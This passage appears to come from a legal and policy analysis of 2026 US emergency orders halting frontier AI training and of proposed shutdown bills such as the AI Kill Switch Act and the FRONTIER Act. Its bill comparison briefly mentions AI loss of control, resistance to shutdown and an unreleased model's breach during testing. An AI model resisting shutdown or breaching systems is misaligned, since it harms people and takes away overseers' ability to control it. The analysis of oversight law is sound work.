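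Jefferson's main example of a justified officer was General James Wilkinson, who arrested suspected conspirators in New Orleans and sent them away, although the law entitled them to a trial there. Jefferson wanted people to judge Wilkinson by what he had known at the time, including a false report that a British fleet was coming. An AI official could fairly ask for the same treatment if a frightening test result turned out to be wrong. But Wilkinson is an awkward example, because historians later established that he had been secretly taking money from Spain for years.

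Abraham Lincoln appealed to necessity but also claimed to have acted legally. After the Civil War began in April 1861, with Congress out of session, he called up volunteers, enlarged the army and navy, and let commanders detain people without trial. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, he said that he had taken the military measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them, and Congress backed him on nearly everything. He was accused of breaking a law by allowing the detentions, despite his oath to execute the laws. He asked whether all the other laws should go unexecuted to save that one, then denied breaking any, because the Constitution doesn't specify who may suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review a detention.

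Lincoln claimed to have done nothing that Congress couldn't have authorised, and he put the matter to a special session he had called. An official could follow his example by asking Congress, on the day she ordered a halt, to approve or end it. She would then be relying more on ratification by Congress than on the slowness of the courts. But Lincoln also ignored Chief Justice Roger Taney's May 1861 ruling that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, and the time-buying argument does not allow officials to ignore court rulings.

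### Justice Jackson on emergencies

In the steel case, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with labour disputes. Officials defending an AI halt would claim that the statute they relied on authorised it, or at least that Congress had been silent. The developer would reply that the statute set conditions the order did not meet.

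Jackson suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He thought they were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them. An official who counts on the courts being slow to review an order does not meet that condition, because for a few weeks no one else can control how the power is used.

As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory, and Truman's lawyers quoted him. Jackson replied that a judge can't treat the self-serving statements of one side's lawyer as authority, even if the judge was that lawyer.

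A defender of a halt order that courts are expected to strike down could find some support in Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu*. He argued that an unconstitutional military order will probably end with the emergency, but that a court opinion upholding it creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials. By that reasoning, a halt order would do less lasting damage if courts struck it down than if they upheld it.

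But an official can't be sure of losing in court. The D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Pentagon's labels against Anthropic, and later officials can cite that ruling. If she withdraws the order before a judge decides, as Lutnick did, later officials can still use its legal theory. Jackson's point supports an order only if the official keeps it in place long enough for a court to reject it.

### Breaking the law openly

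Oren Gross, a law professor, proposes that an official in an extreme emergency may break the law if she publicly admits that the act was illegal and explains why it was necessary. The public then decides, usually through Congress, whether to excuse her. Congress might pass a law protecting her from lawsuits, or she might face prosecution, impeachment or defeat at the next election. She can't know the outcome in advance, and Gross expects this uncertainty to stop her from acting lightly. He developed the model for wars and terrorism and left open exactly how grave an emergency must be.

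Gross objects to stretching a statute to fit an emergency because courts and officials get used to the stretched meaning and keep using it after the crisis. He would rather officials break the law openly and leave the statute as it was, so his model does not defend legally doubtful orders.

Gross's model also can't keep a developer legally bound for three weeks, because it requires the official to admit that her order is illegal. If the commerce secretary announced that she had no legal power to halt a training run but was halting it anyway, her lawyers would have nothing to argue, and a judge could block the order that afternoon. The developer could ignore the order in the meantime with little risk, since a court is unlikely to punish someone for disobeying an order that its author calls illegal. Her admission might persuade the developer to stop voluntarily, but a request could do the same.

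The personal risk that Gross relies on has also shrunk. In 1815 a court fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 after he jailed a judge in New Orleans. He paid it himself, and Congress took 29 years to repay him. Today a president is immune from lawsuits for damages over official acts and, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, from much criminal prosecution. Courts also make it very hard to sue a cabinet secretary personally. If a court strikes down a halt order, the official who signed it risks embarrassment and perhaps her job.

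In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus predicts that once a legislature had excused a few well-meaning lawbreakers, other officials would learn to expect the same forgiveness, and it would make little difference that permission came after the act. He argues that law can still govern emergencies if legislatures pass emergency statutes that judges can supervise.

Dyzenhaus also warns about what he calls grey holes, in which people have some legal rights against the government but too few to be useful. He thinks these do more damage than open lawlessness because they let the government claim to be following the law. He had studied judges in apartheid South Africa, where a 1960s statute let the police hold people for interrogation for up to 90 days. The highest court refused to order that one detainee, Albie Sachs, be given books and writing materials. Dyzenhaus argues that the decision encouraged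 the security forces to believe they could torture prisoners with impunity.

A rich AI developer with a good law firm is not in that position. But an export order somewhat resembles a grey hole, because the company can sue but can't use most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency. Dyzenhaus's criticism applies most clearly to an official who chooses the export statute because it limits those challenges.

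### Politics as the main restraint

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think that lawyers exaggerate how much the law restrains presidents. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that courts and Congress react too slowly to control a modern president in a crisis, and that elections and public opinion provide most of the restraint. A president who needs the public's trust has to earn it, for instance by appointing people from the other party or letting an independent body check his claims. On their view, an official who expects to lose in court should worry mainly about whether people will believe her evidence.

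The June order partly fits this account, because it ended after negotiations and public protest, without a court ruling. But the order was effective in large part because of the law. Anthropic switched off its models only after it received a letter citing a statute. Court rulings have restrained presidents too. Truman returned the steel mills on the day he lost his case, in the middle of a war. An official can't reasonably rely on the developer to respect the law while assuming that she doesn't have to respect it herself.

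### The charge of de facto licensing

The events of 2026 are some evidence of what happens after one doubtful order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, all without clear authority from Congress. The president's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release on 8 July. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" but did not publish it.

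The think tank, a firm critic of this administration, infers OpenAI's motive from the timing. OpenAI may have agreed with the request on its merits, but the inference is plausible because the company had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening. If the inference is right, an 18-day order that no court ruled on helped create a lasting power over companies that had received no order.

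A president could use such a power to help friends. The Center for American Progress imagines one who gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or who holds back a model while a company in which his family has invested releases its own. There is no public evidence that either has happened. But a judge found that the government had punished Anthropic in February for its public criticism, so the fear of political motives is reasonable.

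Two other critics of the June order object that it treated similar models differently. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that if the danger was advanced hacking ability, other developers should have received letters too. He also complains that the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government. EFF, a digital rights group, says that comparable models faced only voluntary testing. It also considers export controls especially easy to abuse.

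An official can have honest reasons to treat companies unequally. If only one company has a dangerous training run under way, an honest official will halt only that one. She might also have evidence that one company's security is much worse than its competitors'. But she should be able to explain why she treated the companies differently and be willing to halt the next company that reaches the same point, even if its chief executive is a friend of the president.

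These objections don't rule out all government intervention. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. EFF accepts that the risk of AI-assisted hacking may eventually justify limited, evenhanded rules. The dispute is mostly about who makes the decision and who can check it.

Slow courts help a corrupt official more reliably than an honest one. An official who halts a model to protect hospitals needs the order to last until the hospitals have installed a patch, which might take three weeks. But if an official's aim is to hurt the company, each day of the order does some damage, starting with the first. For example, Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon didn't bring back the deals the company had already lost.

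### Where the replies hold and where they fail

A defender can say that relying on a doubtful reading is not the same as breaking the law. This is correct but incomplete. Statutes are often unclear, courts often rule unexpectedly, and a government that acted only when it was sure of winning would leave many real powers unused. American tax law similarly lets a taxpayer take a position that will probably lose, usually without a penalty, if the position has a reasonable basis and she discloses it on the return.

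An official could tell the judge on the first day that the legal question is close and ask for a quick ruling, but one who is trying to buy time would avoid doing so. If she wants the ruling to come late, the doubt about the statute is useful to her only as cover. Distinguishing doubtful orders from lawless ones also does little to restrain officials who can search hundreds of statutes for an arguable phrase, because almost any order then counts as merely doubtful.

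Another reply is that an official who obeys the court has preserved the rule of law. Obedience matters a great deal, because it separates a halt order from Lincoln's treatment of Taney and lets a judge end a mistaken or corrupt order. An official who wants a power and honestly thinks she has it makes a real sacrifice when she obeys a ruling against her, because she loses that power.

An official who wants only a three-week halt loses nothing by obeying a judge who blocks her order in the fourth week. She could then issue another order, and with thirteen arguable orders lasting 28 days each, she could stop a company's work for 364 days without disobeying any ruling. She could also avoid rulings altogether by withdrawing each order just before its hearing. Courts would lose patience long before the thirteenth order, but Interior Secretary Salazar kept a drilling moratorium going for 117 days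 with only two.

Defenders also say that catastrophes are rare, so an exception for them would be narrow. That might be true if officials used it only when test results were strong, harm was expected within weeks, and someone could finish the repair work in the time available. Few orders to end a strike or close a newspaper would meet those conditions, and an official who applied them honestly might never sign an order under the exception.

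Claims of impending catastrophe are much more common than catastrophes, and the official who makes such a claim also decides whether it is credible. The problem is worse with AI because developers release new models often and themselves describe some of them as dangerous. If a plausible fear of disaster is enough to justify a legally doubtful order, officials could soon cite such a fear for nearly every new frontier model. Developers would then need permission before each release, under a licensing system that Congress never approved.

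## Ways to gain the time with less legal doubt

An official who still wants a halt order can draft it to make a judge less likely to block it quickly and to reduce the developer's losses while it lasts. She may also be able to gain the same time without such an order, by asking the developer or a court for a pause, or by using a shutdown power if Congress creates one.

### Drafting an order that lasts longer and costs less

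The most useful template for drafting an order is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. Its sponsors clearly wrote the section on emergency orders with lawsuits in mind. An official can copy many of the bill's clauses today, but doing so wouldn't give her the legal authority that passing the bill would.

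A narrow order names one model and one activity, such as a single stage of training, and leaves the company free to run safety tests and sell its other products. The company loses less, so its claim of irreparable harm is weaker. But a narrow order is easier to work around. In the earlier example, the median gain falls from 19 days to 13 if only half the relevant work stops. The bill limits workarounds by extending an order to modified versions of the named model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It also allows an order to cover only certain users, or only uses that lack a particular safeguard. Such wording might have let Commerce address the flaw in Fable 5 without cutting off every foreign user.

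A short fixed term rules out a very long halt. If the order in the worked example expired after 30 days, the mean gain would fall from 32 days to about 15. But a judge may be more patient with a short order, as Justice Kavanaugh was when he left the first eviction ban in force for its last few weeks. If the end date cut the chance of a temporary restraining order (TRO) in the first week from 35 per cent to 15, the mean gain would still be only about 18 days, but the chance of finishing a 21-day patch would rise from 65 per cent to 85. A short term also limits the cost of idle chips. At the earlier figure of $6 million a day, 30 days would cost $180 million and 180 days about $1.1 billion. However, a developer can wait for the order to expire. Officials can reduce that problem by stating what repair would end the halt early, which the FRONTIER Act would require wherever a repair could remove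 the danger.

Written findings probably add more days than anything else an official can put in an order. Using the invented averages from earlier, a well-documented order gains 68 days and a thin one gains 13. But findings take time to write. In the patch example, a typical order helped only if officials issued it when the run had 16 to 35 days left, and a week of drafting uses up more than a third of that period. The bill would let the secretary act on a preliminary determination and write the full findings later. Without such a law, a judge will look mainly at what officials had when they signed, so an official in a hurry should at least attach the test results and a page or two of reasons.

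Equal treatment means sending the same order to any developer whose model reaches the same point. This makes a claim of retaliation harder to prove and stops a close rival from reaching the dangerous capability during the halt. But each extra developer adds to the cost and can sue. If two developers each have a 65 per cent chance of remaining halted for 21 days, and their cases are independent, the chance that both remain halted is about 42 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because judges read each other's rulings. An official can limit the number of orders by publishing the test result that triggers one and halting only the developers that have reached it.

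Offering fast court review conflicts most directly with the aim of buying time. The official could promise to file her whole record within two days and ask for a ruling in about two and a half weeks, if the developer agrees not to seek a TRO. Judge Lin took 17 days on a similar schedule in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. An order that lasted 20 days would gain about 15 days. That is less than the median in the worked example, but the agreement would remove most of the risk of losing in the first week, and 15 days is long enough for a job like OpenAI's two-week hardening in the summer. An official who expects a judge to agree with her loses little by making the offer.

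Compensating the developer would make a halt fairer and probably longer. The emergency tariffs survived for 268 days after the first ruling against them partly because the government promised refunds, and a promise to pay for idle chips would likewise make the developer's loss look repairable. However, money can't restore a lost lead over competitors. Federal officials also generally may not commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so the official would have to ask Congress for it. Payment could also make everyone too comfortable with a halt that has no legal basis.

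She can include that request in the same bill that would ratify the order. If both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, most of the statutory objections disappear. If Congress votes it down, the developer will cite the vote in court, and the government's position becomes much weaker under Justice Jackson's test. Congress may also do nothing, as it did when President Truman reported the steel seizure to it twice. Asking for ratification also invites the question of why the official needs it. If she believes the statute covers the order, she can say so and explain that she wants Congress to confirm it.

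### Asking the developer

OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The limits began after the 12 June order against Anthropic and ended when the administration approved a broad release on 8 July, so they lasted less than four weeks. A typical halt order might last about as long, but in this case there was no order for a court to block.

It is doubtful that OpenAI's agreement was fully voluntary. OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns, and it later paused training without any known order. But it waited for approval before the wider release, as a company would if it needed a licence. The agreement was voluntary only if OpenAI could have refused and launched on schedule without expecting consequences, and after 12 June its lawyers could hardly have promised that.

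So the episode is weak evidence that requests work without threats. If OpenAI agreed because of the June order, which was legally doubtful, such a request would be less effective once a court rejected a similar order.

Officials can make a request more genuinely voluntary by putting it in writing, with the evidence, an end date and a statement that refusal carries no penalty. That assurance probably makes companies less likely to agree. But a company might still accept a 14-day delay that it would fight if ordered, because it keeps control of its engineers and decides how to use the time. If the danger concerns several developers, a joint pause could expose them to antitrust suits. The Defense Production Act provides for voluntary agreements that give participants a defence to such suits, but arranging one takes time. The government did not complete its first Covid-19 agreement on medical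 supplies until August 2020.

The one serious risk of asking first is that a developer determined to release its model could do so while officials wait for an answer. A deadline of a day or two limits that risk. If the developer refuses, the government can show the refusal to a judge.

### Asking a court for the halt

A government can also ask a judge to order the halt, so that the court rules before the developer has to stop. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tried this against OpenAI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he moved for a temporary injunction in a state court in Highlands County on 28 September, as part of a lawsuit Florida had brought in June. He asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT.

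The motion cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The state also pointed to public support for a slower pace from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and argued that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

The motion gained no time in its first days. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed it, and restarted on 1 October. The filing doesn't show whether a judge would grant such a request, so anyone considering this route would need to check what the Highlands County court has done since. Florida also faces several obstacles. Much of its motion is about children and misleading claims, which have little to do with training future models. A single state judge may be reluctant to control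 research that a California company does for the whole world. And a chief executive's support for an industry-wide slowdown doesn't mean he agrees that his company should stop on its own.

A federal suit could work faster. In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked a court to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge granted a temporary restraining order on 15 June, and further court orders kept most of the restraint in place until the Supreme Court ruled against the government on 30 June. The government gained 15 days with a weak case and without issuing any order of its own. But *The Washington Post* began publishing its own copy on 18 June, which made the delay less useful. Halting one AI developer would also be less useful if a rival kept working.

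To bring such a suit, the government needs a legal claim, and no federal statute plainly makes it illegal to train a dangerous model. The government could argue that the training run is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger to the public, but that claim is also legally doubtful. The advantage of suing is that a judge considers the doubt before anyone has to stop training. If the judge refuses to order a halt, the official has lost perhaps two days and has not shut anyone down unlawfully. The official will then find it very hard to justify issuing the order anyway.

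### The shutdown bills in Congress

In the summer of 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the government an express power to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The table describes both bills as they were introduced.

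| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened outside testing, such as loss of control, resistance to shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An imminent risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
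| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable on new findings |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, fines of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison |
| Review | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, who has five days to answer; review in the D.C. Circuit | Hearing before the department; a federal trial court in Washington can review final orders, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit |

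Either bill would make it expensive to defy a training halt. Under the sanctions statute, three weeks of forbidden training might cost about $7.9 million if, as in the earlier reading, each day counts as one violation. The maximum penalty would be $210 million under the FRONTIER Act and $420 million under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not help with the danger described at the start, a model still in training that government testers expect to be able to attack power grids, because the bill applies only after an incident. It also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that excludes any new model, though the homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions by rule. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill may not even cover the Hugging Face breach, which began inside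 a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would require the government to verify a shutdown through an audit, on-site inspection or similar means, a useful feature that the June order apparently lacked.

The FRONTIER Act fits that danger much better because it covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It also gives officials another source of warnings. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed independent assessor, which must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the same assumptions about compliance and catch-up as before, a provisional order lasting the full 45 days would gain about 29 days, and provisional and final orders totaling 135 days would gain about 79.

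A third Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require developers to build a kill switch into advanced models but let the companies decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill therefore wouldn't let an official halt anything, though it could make a shutdown quicker once somebody ordered one. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

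Other proposals are broader or less developed. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years. On 19 November, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would allow emergency action against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The day before, California published recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither the outline nor the California plan specifies what evidence would justify using the power.

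None of these had become law at the start of December 2026. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress met on 3 January, when all unpassed bills die. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

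The November elections improved these bills' chances, but perhaps not by enough. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, which leaves them four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but also that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. An official who faces a danger in the next three weeks can't count on a bill passing in time.

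### A temporary power that Congress can end

The FRONTIER Act requires the commerce secretary to notify Congress within three days of an order, but it gives Congress no special way to cancel one. Adding one would be hard because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule an executive decision by a vote of its chambers alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto.

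A statute can avoid the problem by making the power expire unless Congress votes to extend it. The tariff power that Trump used in February 2026 works this way, with a limit of 150 days. In 2019, Senator Mike Lee proposed ending national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approves them. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule, under which Congress would have to renew emergency powers every two months by a larger majority each time, so that a minority could eventually end them.

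For AI, Congress could let the commerce secretary halt a model for 30 days, with court review from the first day, and require a vote of both chambers for anything longer. Under the earlier assumptions, a full 30-day halt would gain about 20 days. That is almost the same as the median gain from the doubtful order in the worked example, but the halt would be much less likely to end in the first week. Congress would need a way to vote during a recess. In September 2026 the House left for about seven weeks, so a 30-day order issued on its last day would have expired before members returned.

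### What a statute would settle

Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Clear authority would answer most of the arguments in earlier sections. A developer could no longer argue that a production statute can't stop production or that typing a question into a model isn't an export, and would have only a weak argument under the major questions doctrine.

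The FRONTIER Act would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using any other legal authority to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order under the Defense Production Act for that reason would then be plainly unlawful, and the developer could ignore it or sue. The secretary could not issue a series of provisional orders on the same facts either. Officials might still claim a different reason, such as espionage, and a court would then have to decide whether that was their real reason.

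A developer could still bring constitutional claims. It could ask for an injunction on free-speech grounds on the first day, and could argue that it was entitled to a hearing before the halt. The bill would normally give it notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too immediate.

The bill gives less protection against abuse by officials. Courts could not review a provisional order until it became final, except on claims that the act itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company that thinks officials halted its model to punish its criticism would be challenging one order rather than the act or the secretary's authority, so it might have to wait. Even if it asked for a hearing on the first day, it could wait up to 37 days for the order to lapse or become final. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as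 barring constitutional claims and might not read this one that way. But as written, the bill would have kept Anthropic from using its strongest argument against the Pentagon for more than a month.

The facts would also remain in dispute, because whether an unfinished model creates a material risk of hurting more than 50 people is a forecast, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The bill helps by making the secretary share the information she relied on and carry the burden of proof at the hearing, but it can't resolve uncertain test results. A developer could also still seek compensation, since the emergency provisions offer none.

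### A checklist for choosing between these routes

1. Name the model, the harmful step and the date by which it will happen. If the danger is months away, work on legislation.
2. Name the job that needs the time, who will do it and how many days it takes. An order without a statute behind it is a poor way to get more than about four weeks.
3. Check whether Congress has passed a shutdown law since December 2026. If it has, use that law, because it may forbid every other route.
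4. Ask the developer in writing, with a deadline of a day or two, unless the request itself would probably set off a release. If it agrees to enough time, don't issue an order.
5. If it refuses, ask whether the government has a claim it could take to a judge that day. A TRO against the developer gives the same halt with a court's approval.
6. Before signing an order, find out whether the lawyers who will defend it believe their reading of the statute. If they don't, don't sign.
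7. Limit the order to the dangerous work, give it an end date and attach the evidence. Be ready to send the same order to any rival that reaches the same point.
8. On the day the order goes out, offer the developer a quick hearing and send Congress a bill to ratify the order and pay for the idle chips.
9. Decide in advance what to do if a judge blocks the order after a week. If a week would achieve nothing, the order needs a much better chance of surviving longer.
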